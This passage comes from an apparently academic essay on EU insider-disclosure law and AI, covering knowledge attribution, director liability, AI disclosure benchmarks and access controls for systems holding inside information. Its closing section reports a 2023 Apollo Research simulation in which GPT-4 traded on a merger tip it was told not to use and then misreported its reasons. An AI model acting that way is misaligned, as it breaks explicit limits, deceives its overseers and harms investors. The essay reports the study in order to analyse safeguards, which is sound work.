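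The Listing Act has made Poelzig and Dittrich's position harder to defend. Under one of its recitals, an issuer should disclose a one-off event, such as a factory fire, as soon as it "becomes aware" of it. They answer that the recital covers only one-off events, that there is no good reason to treat protracted processes differently, and that the lawmakers never debated a knowledge requirement. But the two cases could be treated equally by requiring knowledge in both, so their answer to the recital is weaker than their reading of the article itself.

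In a lawsuit over Volkswagen's diesel scandal, a British pension fund and other investors want damages from Porsche SE for staying silent. Porsche SE, a separately listed holding company with 32 employees and a large stake in Volkswagen, had the same chief executive as Volkswagen. In May 2014, Volkswagen's head of quality assurance addressed a note to the chief executive reporting that Volkswagen cars had exceeded the limits for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 in road tests in the United States. Volkswagen told the market about the irregularities on 22 September 2015. There is a dispute over when Volkswagen's top managers learned of the manipulation and how much they knew.

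The higher regional court in Stuttgart considered whether Porsche SE knew what its chief executive might have learned in his other job, at Volkswagen. According to Porsche SE (2023), which welcomed the ruling, the court held that knowledge about circumstances at Volkswagen may not be attributed to the holding company. On appeal, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, stayed the case and referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In its order, *II ZB 9/23* (2025), it asks whether an issuer must publish only once it has "attributable knowledge", and whether national law determines what counts as such knowledge. It also raises the problem of a director who owes one company secrecy about what the other would have to publish.

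The questions concern the 2003 directive that MAR replaced, so an answer would not directly bind courts on Article 17. It would still carry weight, because the older duty also required publication "as soon as possible". The court's referral also makes the debate a question of EU law, which undercuts Poelzig and Dittrich's remark a few months earlier that, to the best of their knowledge, other member states do not have this debate.

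A knowledge requirement would have awkward effects for a company with an AI system (this is an inference from the dispute; neither camp makes this argument). A court would have to decide whether an alert that nobody has opened counts as the company's knowledge. If it did not, a company could lower its legal risk by searching less or by letting alerts pile up. A better search would create more duties, because it would bring more facts to the attention of people whose knowledge counts. If the duty exists regardless of knowledge, a better search helps the company meet it without adding new duties. This seems a good practical reason to prefer Poelzig and Dittrich's reading, however one interprets the German word.

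### From permission to duty

If Article 17 presupposes a reasonable organisation, then at some point a reasonable organisation includes AI. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that the law can require AI only where the extra cost to the issuer is lower than the extra benefit to the market. They base this on the law's reason for placing the duty to disclose on the issuer, which is that the issuer can usually supply information about itself more cheaply than anyone else.

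Invented figures show how the test might work. The appliance maker is worth €2 billion, and investors trade 0.2 per cent of its shares each day, or €4 million. Its order system shows that a big customer has left, but nobody has noticed, and the shares are about 5 per cent too expensive. Buyers therefore overpay by roughly €200,000 a day. A system that found the fact ten trading days earlier would save them about €2 million. If it cost €300,000 a year and found one such fact a year, the duty would seem obvious.

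But the sellers receive what the buyers overpay, so the market as a whole has not lost €2 million. The benefit is more accurate prices and investors' greater willingness to trade. There are no ready figures for either, and Poelzig and Dittrich offer no way of measuring them. A court would probably rely on the rougher indicators they also give: how much the information matters for the price, how far the technology outperforms people and at what cost, and whether there is too much data for people to handle.

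Poelzig and Dittrich concluded in August 2025 that issuers had no general duty to use AI, but expected this to change for information inside the company. They see no such duty for outside information, because the issuer can find it no more cheaply than other people can. In a summary for the Oxford law blog, they write that AI support may over time become "a de facto necessity". Their test depends on the price and quality of software, so its result can change from year to year, and a board that relied on the 2025 conclusion would need to check it regularly.

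The law could therefore end up requiring a machine to find the facts and a person to decide about them. The person would see mostly what the machine had selected. A general counsel can reject an alert she thinks is mistaken, but she can't act on a contract the system never showed her unless someone also checks samples of what it left out.

### When the false information comes from outside

Deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, recordings or videos that pass for real, are another test of the same ideas. Suppose a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, circulates a fake video of a company's chief executive admitting to financial trouble. The short seller has manipulated the market, but it is harder to decide whether the company has to say anything.

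A false statement is not normally inside information. But German case law requires an issuer to correct false information it has itself published, such as a misleading press release, if knowledge of the true facts would be inside information. Poelzig and Dittrich extend this duty to a deepfake that a reasonable investor would take to come from the issuer. The company does not have to search the internet for fakes, but once it actually knows of one, it must correct it by a formal announcement if the correction would be likely to affect the price.

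The scholars' cost argument explains why they require knowledge here but reject that requirement for facts inside the company. A company can search its own files more cheaply than outsiders can, but it has no such advantage in searching social media. Once somebody has pointed out a fake, the company can recognise it much more easily than outsiders can, because it can ask the chief executive. The duty they propose therefore starts at that point. A company may still choose to search, and the journal version of the paper, Dittrich's *Artificial intelligence and EU insider regulation*, also considers using AI to detect deepfakes.

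In their blog summary, Poelzig and Dittrich insist that the decision to correct a deepfake must stay with human judgement. Even an announcement as short and urgent as "this video is fake" can require judgement. Suppose the message of a fake video is that the company is about to lose its main bank, and the company is in fact in secret talks with that bank about a missed payment. The message is partly true, so a flat denial could mislead the market, much as Basic's denials of its merger talks did. Silence might let a rumour spread that is accurate enough to end the company's right to keep quiet. Somebody who knows about the talks has to word the correction, and probably to decide whether the company must now disclose them.

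### Directors who rely on AI

A director owes duties to the company as well. Poelzig and Dittrich keep these separate from the issuer's duty to the market, and the distinction matters because company law gives directors more leeway. Under the business judgement rule, courts do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable care and on adequate information, even if it turned out badly. The United States and Germany have adopted the rule explicitly, while Britain and France reach a similar result through procedural hurdles and rules of evidence.

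The protection depends on adequate information, and Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, expect AI to change what counts as adequate. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a Delaware court found that directors had breached their duties by preparing a decision poorly; it did not hold that the decision itself was wrong. German law requires directors to act "on the basis of appropriate information". If software can read far more than a board's staff, a board that decides without it may one day count as uninformed. Helleringer and Möslein call this the "AI judgment rule". Directors may still weigh the cost of more information against its value, but courts can review how they did so.

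Their evidence that AI informs decisions better is uneven. One example, Coca-Cola's reported 189 per cent uplift in sales from data-driven marketing, has little bearing on boardroom decisions. They are more careful about the limits. Predictions are much more useful where past data resemble the case at hand. They report that in executive hiring, 70 per cent of the variance in later performance remains unexplained. By the same reasoning, a system could learn a good deal about profit warnings from thousands of earlier ones, but little about the first cyber-attack of its kind.

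The business judgement rule protects discretion, and an issuer that holds inside information and cannot lawfully delay disclosure has none. A director cannot defend a breach of Article 17 by calling silence a business judgement. The rule fits better with decisions about which system to buy, whom to put on the disclosure committee, and whether to use a delay that the law permits.

In those choices, a duty to consult AI could push directors towards obeying it. A finance director might receive an estimate that a piece of news will move the price by 7 per cent, think it far too high and advise the company to treat the news as minor. If she is wrong, the estimate will be the main evidence against her. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can say that she relied on the best available tool. It is therefore safer for her to follow the estimate, whatever she thinks of it. Helleringer and Möslein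 cite studies in which people tended to rely entirely on AI advice, especially on questions involving many numbers. They recommend training, but training will not remove a director's incentive to follow the estimate.

Existing doctrine offers some help to a director who disagrees with the software. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, points out that the business judgement rule does not require optimal decisions and leaves room for intuition. Directors may delegate, and sometimes must seek expert advice, but they have to take responsibility for their decisions and keep supervising what they delegate. On this view, a director who can state her reasons for disagreeing with the software deserves the same protection as one who agrees with it. A court might not take that view after a price collapse.

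*Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Zetzsche, Arner, Buckley and Tang, 2020) makes a related proposal for financial regulation. It addresses the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its result, by making particular senior managers personally responsible for the AI in their area, with independent AI review committees in some cases. This would add to a bank's usual three lines of defence (the business units, control functions such as compliance, and internal audit). A manager who may lose her career over a failure has a reason to examine a system before buying it, and to refuse one that nobody can explain.

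Britain and Hong Kong already require certain financial firms to assign responsibilities to named managers, but an appliance maker is under no such regime. Zetzsche and colleagues think their approach could work in any regulated industry, and Annunziata's second amendment would take issuers some way towards it. But Annunziata is concerned with liability after a failure, while manager responsibility is meant to prevent the failure. Although the paper's subtitle is *Putting the Human in the Loop*, its logic does not require a person to approve each output. A manager can be fully answerable for a system that publishes by itself if she is a human in command, meaning that she chose the system, set its limits and can switch it off. For disclosure, the proposal therefore supports having a responsible person more clearly than it supports leaving the final decision to a person.

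### Objections and replies

A missed disclosure is a breach regardless of who made the decision. Annunziata makes this point, and it can also be used against his argument, though he does not raise that objection. If the system never finds the lost customer, no file reaches the general counsel and she never gets to decide. If the file does reach her and she wrongly dismisses it, the company has still broken Article 17. In neither case does leaving the final decision to a person prevent the breach or protect investors from a loss.

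The best reply to this objection is that the person making the final decision was never meant to prevent every breach. Her decision gives a court something it knows how to examine: what she had in front of her, what she asked and why she said no. This reply works for the file she dismissed, but it works for the customer nobody found only if somebody was also responsible for the search. That is why Annunziata needs his organisational duty as well as a named person. A human signature at the end, on its own, leaves a large part of the liability problem unsolved.

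The EU could introduce strict liability, making issuers compensate investors for any missing or false announcement, regardless of fault. Nobody would then need to find a careless person, so the main reason for requiring a human to make the final decision would disappear. Annunziata considers two changes to liability rules when he discusses algorithmic trading. He rejects making the AI itself liable, since hardly any legal system gives legal status to an algorithm. He is also sceptical of strict liability because it could hinder competition, restrict economic freedom and conflict with the principle that regulation should not favour one technology over another.

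Those reasons are less convincing for disclosure than for trading, though Annunziata does not make this comparison. A rule that made the issuer pay for every missed announcement would be neutral between technologies, because it would apply equally to a tired lawyer's mistake and a software fault. But companies would protect themselves by publishing anything that might matter, and investors would have to find the important news among the trivia. Annunziata wants issuers to publish less and better. Still, his argument is good for the law as it stands but weaker as a reason to keep that law, because he ties his conclusion to MAR's current structure and its application under national law. A harmonised liability rule would remove much of its support.

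A third difficulty is that a person can answer for a decision without having made it. Montagnani and Passador (2026) raise this problem about company boards in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*. The EU's AI Act does not regulate boards directly, but it requires oversight and documentation of AI systems. Montagnani and Passador fear that these requirements will produce what the scholar Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which paperwork replaces judgement. Under the business judgement rule, courts defer to directors because directors are supposed to make their own decisions. If a board merely adopts a system's output, they argue, the rule protects "abdication".

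Montagnani and Passador would keep the rule where AI informs human judgement and withhold its protection where AI replaces it. They compare AI to human advisers. In the *Del Monte* case of 2011, a Delaware court faulted directors for relying on financial advisers with a conflict of interest without questioning them properly, and Montagnani and Passador expect courts to want similar diligence towards AI. They suggest that directors could show real engagement through records of deliberation, procedures for escalating strange outputs and a note of any disagreement with the algorithm's recommendation.

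These are also documents, though, so a company can produce a record of deliberation as mechanically as a signature, and a language model can write a very plausible one. A note of disagreement is harder to fake usefully because it commits a named person to a view that later events may prove wrong. But a file without such notes proves little, since the system may have been right each time.

The objection counts directly against Poelzig and Dittrich's textual argument, because the supervisor can use the name on a notice required under MAR to identify whom to contact, but not to tell whether that person thought about the decision. Zetzsche and colleagues offer the most promising reply, which is that people who expect to answer for a result will examine it more carefully. Legal reasoning cannot settle whether they do, because that is a question about behaviour.

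The last objection, inferred from the rules and the cases, is that human review delays publication. If the issuer must publish as soon as possible, each minute of review seems to need a justification. In the Hybricon case, the two sellers placed their orders within six minutes of the email, while the company took 48 minutes to publish. A system that recognised the email and released a notice within a minute might have removed the sellers' advantage.

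Poelzig and Dittrich's standard partly answers this, because it depends on how quickly a properly managed organisation could have published, and proper management includes checking that an announcement is correct. But the duty to be quick cannot settle whether the review is a necessary step or an avoidable delay, because that depends on whether the law requires a person to carry it out. A notice that comes 45 minutes late and a false notice both harm people who trade in the meantime, but the false one also moves the price for everybody and carries the company's authority. The company can correct it, but the trades will normally stand.

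Some of the conflict disappears if the person decides earlier. A bidder in Hybricon's position knows weeks ahead that it will either win or lose. Its general counsel could assess both outcomes in advance, approve a text for each, and authorise the system to send the right one when the formal notice arrives. She would have judged the likely effect on the share price without time pressure, and her name on the announcement would reflect that judgement. This works only for events that the company can foresee in some detail. If the buyer unexpectedly splits the order between two manufacturers, neither text is true, and the system has to stop and call her.

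## Tests of AI systems on disclosure work

A general counsel who lets a system send a text she approved in advance relies on it to detect when the text no longer fits the circumstances. Researchers have tested AI on finding important information, assessing its effect on the share price, and drafting disclosures. Most of the tests use American documents, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes companies' filings and much of its correspondence about them. Companies rarely release their internal files, so the models mostly search documents written for outsiders, whereas a real search for inside information would start with emails, contracts and sales figures.

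### Turning the regulator's letters into a test

Before a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), SEC staff read its draft filing and send back numbered comments. If the draft attributes 40 per cent revenue growth to "strong demand", the staff may ask what drove the demand. The company replies and amends the draft, often over several rounds, and the SEC later publishes the letters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FilingLoop*, used these letters to test whether AI agents, programs in which a language model uses tools over many steps, can do both the SEC's part of this work and the company's.

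The test uses 380 review rounds, dating from 2016 to 2026, from 96 of 300 candidate companies. Each round is one task. AI models split the staff's 3,012 comments into 6,099 requirements, each describing one thing the company had to do, and further model runs audited the result. About three-quarters of the requirements call for a change to the filing. The rest call for an explanation to the staff, supporting material or a commitment. Half of the requirements depend on facts that the company had to supply.

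One agent, the Reviewer, plays the SEC staff. It sees the draft and the earlier correspondence but not the staff's actual letter, so it has to work out what is missing. The other agent, the Filer, plays the company's lawyers. It answers the Reviewer's comments, edits the draft, and can request facts from a service that holds what the real company revealed in that round. The Reviewer then checks the new version. The two have up to three of these exchanges.

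A separate evaluator, also a language model, compares the Reviewer's comments with the real letter and looks for each requirement in the final documents. If the Filer promises an amendment in its reply and never makes it, the requirement fails. Requirements that the Reviewer never raised also count as failures, so the overall score is a product:

**requirements fulfilled = share found × share of those found that the Filer fulfilled**

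In the basic version this was 35.45% × 68.50% = 24.28%.

A comment counts as fully resolved only if all its requirements pass. One comment to the company Evolus, about an amended purchase agreement, had five requirements. The Filer added the missing payment amounts and the terms of a $20 million note. It also had the company's reasons for keeping the exact royalty rates confidential, but left those reasons out of the reply. Three requirements passed and two failed, so the comment remained unresolved.

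### Better at repairing than at finding

The main system had two versions, both running on the model gpt-6.1-sol. In the fixed version, the agents started every task with the same instructions. In the evolving version, the model did not change, but it turned the scores from each batch of up to 16 tasks into written guidance, which the agents used on later tasks. In an earlier, smaller run, for instance, a filing that contradicted itself led to a rule that the Filer should search the whole draft for conflicting statements. The Filer later applied the rule to a company that had described its choice of accounting rules in two incompatible ways.

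| System | Requirements fulfilled | Comments fully resolved | Tasks with every requirement met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed guidance, gpt-6.1-sol | 24.28% | 16.90% | 15 of 380 |
| Guidance carried from case to case, gpt-6.1-sol | 27.96% | 20.75% | 19 of 380 |
| Best outside system, claude-opus-5.5 | 23.74% | 16.37% | 20 of 380 |

The guidance helped and added 5.8 per cent to the cost. Most requirements were still unmet, mainly because the Reviewer had not found the problem. In the evolving version, 4,394 requirements were unmet at the end, and the Reviewer had never raised 3,851 of them (87.6 per cent). The Filer fulfilled 1,705 of the 2,248 requirements the Reviewer raised, or about three-quarters. If it had fulfilled them all, the overall score would still have been only 36.86 per cent.

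The evaluator also looked for harmful edits, meaning those that added an unsupported claim, introduced a contradiction or damaged a sound passage. It found at least one in 5.8 per cent of the audited tasks with fixed guidance (about 22 tasks) and in 4.5 per cent with evolving guidance (about 17). Zhang and colleagues did not grade how serious the edits were. In an IPO review, the staff may still catch such an error in the next round. A harmful error in roughly one case in twenty would be far too many for a system that releases announcements by itself, because there would be no later round of review.

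These figures may not apply to an issuer's daily work. All but two of the tasks concern IPO filings, which are long documents that lawyers write over months, whereas an announcement of inside information may be a page written in an afternoon. The evaluator ran on the same model as the agents in the main system. The team reviewed the evaluator manually but did not measure how often it agrees with people.

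There is also no human baseline, because nobody gave the 380 drafts to a second SEC examiner or a law firm to see how many of the staff's concerns they would find. Two experienced examiners might well write rather different letters about the same draft, so finding 37 per cent of one letter could be a poor result or quite a respectable one. This variation also affects the gap between finding problems and repairing them. The original examiner's personal choices lower the Reviewer's score, because it has to predict them, but hardly affect the Filer's, because it is given the comment to respond to. Some of the gap would probably remain in a comparison with people, but how much is unknown.

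### Sorting events by type

Finding an event is easier when the document states it openly. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels companies' Form 8-K filings with 119 types of event, such as the departure of a chief executive or the completion of a merger. A model proposes the labels and supports each with a quotation, and software rejects any quotation that doesn't largely match the filing's text. A second model call then receives only the quotation and the definition of the event type, and rates how well they fit from 1 to 5.

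The system produced 601,088 labels for filings from 2022 to 2026. A stronger model checked a sample and judged about 73 per cent of the labels correct overall, and 96 per cent of those with the top rating. Using a separate second call to rate the labels mattered, because when the first model rated its own labels as it went along, it gave three-quarters of them the top rating.

Judging by the published figures, a company that built its alerts this way and read only those with the top rating would probably miss more than half of the correct ones. Labels with the top rating make up 34 per cent of the total, and 96.4 per cent of them are correct, so correct labels with that rating make up about 33 per cent of the total. Correct labels of every rating make up 73 per cent. Losing so many may be acceptable to a researcher with half a million labels, but an issuer breaches Article 17 by missing a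 single fact. The sample also contains only labels that the system produced, so it cannot show how many events the system overlooked.

Even a correct label is a poor guide to how an announcement will affect the share price. Dolphin and colleagues found that the departure of a chief executive moved the price by more than two standard deviations, well outside its usual daily range, in only 17 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the routine appointment of an officer. A rule that treated every departure as price-sensitive and every appointment as not would often be wrong.

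### Estimating the effect on the price

Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi (2026), in *Accounting for News*, measured how much of a price move the text of an announcement can explain. They used a language model to convert about 466,000 Form 8-K filings from 2014 to 2023 into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each filing's content. To keep out later information, they chose a model whose training text ended before 2014. They used these numbers in a linear formula to predict each share's move on the day, relative to the market. The text explained 5.5 per cent of the variance in these moves.

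Suppose that, before anyone reads the announcement, the likely price moves have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Knowing the text reduces this to 4 × √(1 − 0.055), or about 3.9 points. That is little help to a finance director who wants to know whether the price will fall by 2 per cent or 8. The average covers many routine filings, however, and other news moves prices on the same day. A linear formula may also miss part of what a text says. The first day's price is itself an imperfect standard for judging predictions, because returns over the following week added about a tenth to the part of the move that the text explained.

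Asking a model directly for a forecast has not worked much better, at least with small models. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the management commentary from 45,964 American quarterly reports and had them score how the share price would react. The scores were used to rank companies that reported on the same day, and this ranking was compared with the ranking of their actual share price moves. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the best result was about 0.076. Adding data on how each company's results compared with the others' helped slightly, but adding analysts' expectations did not help as much.

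The same team also had the models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. When the models started from the analysts' average forecast and adjusted it, 59.5 per cent of their forecasts fell within the analysts' range, up from 41.1 per cent, but the forecasts became less accurate. A finance director who judged an estimate by whether it looked like an analyst's would therefore prefer the less accurate version.

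Stronger systems may do better. *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, from UChicago News, reports that the standard tool for explaining price moves on results days, the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts (the earnings surprise), explains only about 5 per cent of same-day moves. It also reports that economists at Chicago Booth have trained models to outperform standard forecasts and opened a competition to improve on them. A benchmark by Ralph Koijen and Bradford Levy limits the systems to information available when the company announces its earnings, according to LeCompte's *Explaining Earnings Announcement Stock Returns Using LLMs*.

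That restriction is essential because a model's training text may include what happened next. If it includes news reports of a profit warning and the crash that followed, the model can "predict" the crash from memory. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) addresses this problem in tests of AI trading agents. It separates events before and after each model's training cutoff, runs each decision with and without the company's name, and checks what the model remembers when it receives no input. An issuer's unpublished news always falls after the cutoff, so a vendor's success rate on famous past announcements is a poor guide to how the model would perform on that news.

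The choice of model also affects the estimate. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) used six leading models to predict returns from the same headlines. The predictions differed substantially, which they attribute to systematic differences in causal reasoning rather than noise. A company could run two models from different providers and have a person look more closely when their estimates differ widely. Agreement would be less informative, since both models may have learned the same mistaken pattern.

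None of these tests directly measures how well AI systems answer the legal question. Under the reasonable-investor test in Article 7, a company need not forecast the size of the price move. A model that ranks quarterly reports badly might still recognise that the loss of a company's only factory matters to investors. To test models on the legal question, researchers would need a set of borderline cases with independent opinions from experienced lawyers, and a record of how often those lawyers disagreed.

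The closest legal test comes from China. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, collected 1,389 official documents on insider trading and had models work out when the inside information came into being, who knew of it, who traded, what they gained and what penalty should follow. Legal experts had marked an average of 43 steps or facts in each document, and OpenAI's o1-mini reproduced 72 per cent of them. The models worked from case descriptions in which an authority that knew how events turned out had already picked out the relevant facts. A general counsel deciding whether talks have become inside information has to pick out the relevant facts without knowing how the talks will end.

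### Facts that a model can quote but does not use

Finding a fact does not guarantee that it affects the assessment. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, took material from the annual reports of twelve American companies and added one paragraph about a specific risk to each, such as a legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They asked a model whether to buy or sell the shares and recorded the probability it gave to selling. They then replaced the paragraph with five neutral ones of the same length, one at a time, and calculated:

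**influence = probability of selling with the risk paragraph − average probability with the neutral paragraphs**

If the model's estimated probability is 41.2 per cent with the risk paragraph and averages 38.0 per cent without it, the paragraph's influence is 3.2 percentage points.

Next, they surrounded this material with unrelated accounting and legal text, lengthening the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) without changing the facts about the company. In their main model, which has 9 billion parameters, the risk paragraph's influence fell from 3.2 points at 2,000 tokens to 0.5 at 8,000, 0.1 at 32,000 and 0.4 at 128,000. For comparison, they also inserted irrelevant paragraphs, which shifted the answers slightly too. From 32,000 tokens on, the risk paragraph had no more effect than an irrelevant one. Yet when they asked the model directly about the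 risk, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length.

In longer documents, the model still usually ranked risks correctly by severity, but its scores differed much less. Liu and Liu wrote seven versions of each paragraph, from nearly harmless to nearly bankrupt. The probability of selling differed by 23 points between the mildest and most severe versions in short documents, but by only 4 in the longest. The model still ordered pairs of versions correctly 79 per cent of the time, down from 93. A disclosure committee that received such an assessment might see the most serious risk listed first, but with a score so low that it seemed hardly to matter.

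Larger models did better. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the influence was 10.5 points in the short document and still 3.4 in the longest. A commercial model, qwen3.8-max, raised its estimate of the probability of default by 6.1 points in the short document and 3.2 in the longest, where Liu and Liu could no longer distinguish the effect from that of an irrelevant paragraph. With only twelve companies, the decline for this model was not statistically significant. When they removed real risk disclosures from twenty complete annual reports, the 27-billion-parameter model's judgement did not change, although it had found all twenty disclosures when asked.

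They then tried several remedies on the main model:

| What the model had when it decided | Influence at 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- |
| The full document | 0.4 points |
| The full document and a word-for-word copy of the risk paragraph beside the question | 1.3 points |
| General notes that it had made on each part of the document | −0.1 points |
| The full document and a targeted extract of the risk beside the question | 8.5 points |

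To produce the extract, the model first answered a specific question about the risk, giving the amounts and the current status. An extract that the researchers wrote worked just as well. The general notes failed because they usually omitted the risk, which was missing in 21 of 24 runs on the longest documents. The model had filled the limited space with revenue, expenses and cash. In a separate test, giving the commercial model more time to reason did not restore the influence either.

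Liu and Liu call their paper a very preliminary draft, and their main model is small. The extract produced an influence of 8.5 points in the longest documents, well above the 3.2 points that the paragraph had by itself in the short ones. There is no correct figure for how much a paragraph should influence a decision, so the extract may have corrected the neglect, or it may have made the model overreact to any passage singled out for it.

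### Briefing a disclosure committee

Suppose the kitchen-appliance maker's committee meets in mid-October, while the talks about the restaurant-oven division are still secret. The deal file has thousands of pages. They include a clause in the buyer's offer that lets the buyer withdraw if the division loses its largest customer, and an email from that customer asking to end its contract in December. An AI system that summarises the file in two pages may report the price, the timetable and the parties but omit both the clause and the email. If it then advises on disclosure using only that summary, it can't take account of either.

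A better briefing would put the relevant facts above the question they bear on. In this case, it could state that the buyer may withdraw if the customer leaves, that the customer accounts for 18 per cent of the division's sales, and that the customer has asked to leave on 31 December. It would quote the clause and the email, and the committee would have the full file at hand. The seven questions that Article 17 can raise for an issuer would make good headings, because each needs its own extract. For example, the system would quote the chief executive's podcast under the question about earlier public statements.

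Before relying on the system's assessment, the legal department could repeat Liu and Liu's experiment on a small scale by deleting the customer's email from the file, running the assessment again and comparing the results. If the estimated effect on the price is the same both times, the system has not used the email. Asking the system questions about the file would not reveal this, because it could quote the email accurately without using it in the assessment.

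But the remedy works only if somebody knows which question to ask. An extract about the largest customer is of no use if the real problem is a safety defect in the ovens. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current systems are weakest at the open-ended search needed to find such a problem. The company therefore needs a person who knows the business to add questions to the standard list, and a separate search for matters that the list does not cover. Liu and Liu tested only models, so their results do not show whether committee members would give the extract the right weight.

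### The untested decision to delay

None of these tests had a model judge whether a company should publish inside information or delay it. Experiments on whether AI agents trade on inside tips concern the ban on insider dealing, not disclosure. To test decisions about delay, researchers would have to give the model the company's legitimate interests, its earlier public statements and the state of its confidentiality measures, and compare the model's answer with a reliable one.

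Reliable answers against which to test AI systems are hard to obtain. The SEC's letters publicly record what its staff wanted changed, but an issuer in the EU sends its explanation for a delay to the authority, and the public normally never sees it. Outsiders hear mainly about the delays that went wrong. The Listing Act has left even fewer explanations to study, because companies no longer need a delay procedure for intermediate steps. A national supervisor could build a test from the explanations it holds, with the names removed, although the lack of an objection from the authority would not prove that a delay was lawful.

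A researcher could test whether a system notices contradictions by collecting a company's public statements and inventing an unpublished fact that contradicts one of them. Testing whether the system can judge if an early announcement would harm negotiations is much harder, because nobody can observe what the other side would have done.

Scores on the tested steps soon go out of date. The model that reproduced 72 per cent of the Chinese experts' steps came out in 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. In FilingLoop, written guidance raised the share of requirements fulfilled by 3.7 percentage points with no change of model. A board that uses a published score to decide what software may do should therefore check which model and working method produced the score, and expect both to have changed by the time it buys the software.

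An issuer can also test a system on past events that it has since published, using only those that happened after the model's training cutoff. It gives the system only the documents that existed on a particular day, then compares the alerts with what its own staff noticed. It can repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. With perhaps four price-sensitive events a year, the issuer could not calculate a meaningful success rate, but it could see which documents the system did not flag.

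## AI systems that come to hold inside information

An AI system has to read emails from a large customer to notice that the customer wants to leave, so an issuer's search system will hold inside information, often before anyone has recognised it as such. A bank's assistant may hold much more, because the bank advises many companies at once and keeps their plans on the same servers.

### Trading and leakage

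One risk is that the information influences a trade. Suppose the kitchen-appliance maker is buying back its own shares while secretly negotiating the sale of its restaurant-oven division, and an AI agent chooses when to buy. If the agent can also read the deal file, it may buy more before the announcement, even if nobody told it to use the file. The competitor's offer would add about 6.5 per cent to the group's value, so shareholders who sold €2 million of shares to the company beforehand would miss out on roughly €130,000.

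The other risk is that the information reaches people who should not have it. For example, a salesman might ask the company's assistant why a big order is on hold and get an answer that quotes the buyer's offer. In *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (July 2026), Michael, Griswold and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warned banks and investment managers of "cross-deal contamination". This happens when AI agents load documents from several live deals into one shared knowledge base, and a model working on one deal then retrieves or infers secrets from another. An industrial group with two secret projects has the same problem.

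A leak can also end an issuer's right to stay silent. If 400 employees could have obtained the buyer's offer by asking a chat assistant, the general counsel has to judge whether the talks are still confidential.

Employees can also leak information through AI tools the company never bought. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026) cites surveys on this "shadow AI". In one, 80 per cent of American office workers used AI in their jobs, but only 22 per cent relied exclusively on tools from their employer. In another, 38 per cent of employees shared sensitive work information with AI tools. Most of that information was probably not price-sensitive, but the figures suggest that refusing to provide an assistant will not keep a company's files away from AI.

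### What the system may read and what it may do

Access limits are strongest when they apply before the model receives anything. The software checks which documents the employee may open, searches only those, and passes the matching passages to the model, which cannot quote the buyer's offer if it has not received it. A weaker design gives the model everything and instructs it to keep certain matters from certain users, which works only if the model follows the instruction every time.

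Banks use information barriers to separate the people who advise on deals from those who trade or write research. Michael and colleagues suggest extending these barriers to AI by dividing data by deal team, issuer or contract, encrypting restricted data separately, and requiring approval before a model uses it for research or trading. They point out that a barrier must also cover access to the model. Otherwise, a research analyst who can't open the investment bankers' folders could still get restricted information by questioning the bankers' AI assistant.

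Using a separate system for each deal goes further, because the systems share no memory through which one client's plans could reach another client's team. Manabat proposes separate licences for different teams and admits that this may be cumbersome. Separation also makes disclosure work harder, because a system confined to one deal cannot detect when a fact from another part of the company affects a disclosure decision.

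Logs can record who asked what, which documents the system retrieved and what it answered, though they do not stop anyone from misusing the system. An issuer needs this record to keep its insider list accurate and to work out how far a leak has spread. Michael and colleagues would also record where each restricted data set came from and what the firm may use it for. They would include the date it arrived, because old information is less likely to be material.

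Restricting an issuer's search system to a few folders would make it find fewer problems, and finding problems was already the AI agents' main weakness in the FilingLoop tests. It is more practical to limit what the system can do. It could read widely but have no means of placing orders or sending messages, and only a few people would see its alerts. A trading system, by contrast, should be able to place orders but have no access to unpublished files. Manabat's proposals also support limiting what AI systems can do. A firm could keep them off live trading platforms and communication tools, so that a person has to carry out every external action.

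### A merger tip for GPT-4

A simulation from 2023 shows why written instructions are a poor substitute for access limits. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 manage a share portfolio for a fictional firm. According to Manabat, the agent could look up shares, place trades and send messages to colleagues. The researchers put it under pressure in three ways. A manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, the agent looked for promising low-risk and medium-risk trades and found none, and an employee forecast a market downturn.

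Next, another employee told the agent about an unannounced merger and said the agent was not permitted to trade on the news. In some runs the agent bought the shares anyway. In its written reasoning, it usually acknowledged that this was illegal and then weighed the risk against the benefit to the firm. It also misreported its reasons afterwards.

The agent did not trade every time, and the circumstances affected its choice. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration that Apollo gave at the British government's AI summit. The agent at first refused the trade as too risky. It bought the shares only after the user reminded it of the merger and said that a downturn could finish the firm and that everyone was counting on it. In the experiment, the agent was also more likely to trade when the risk of getting caught was small.

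The researchers were looking for conditions under which a model would misbehave, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a trading system would do so in ordinary use. GPT-4 is also long out of date. The result is best read as a historical counterexample to the idea that a model can safely be given a fact as long as it is told not to use it.

### Tests of later models

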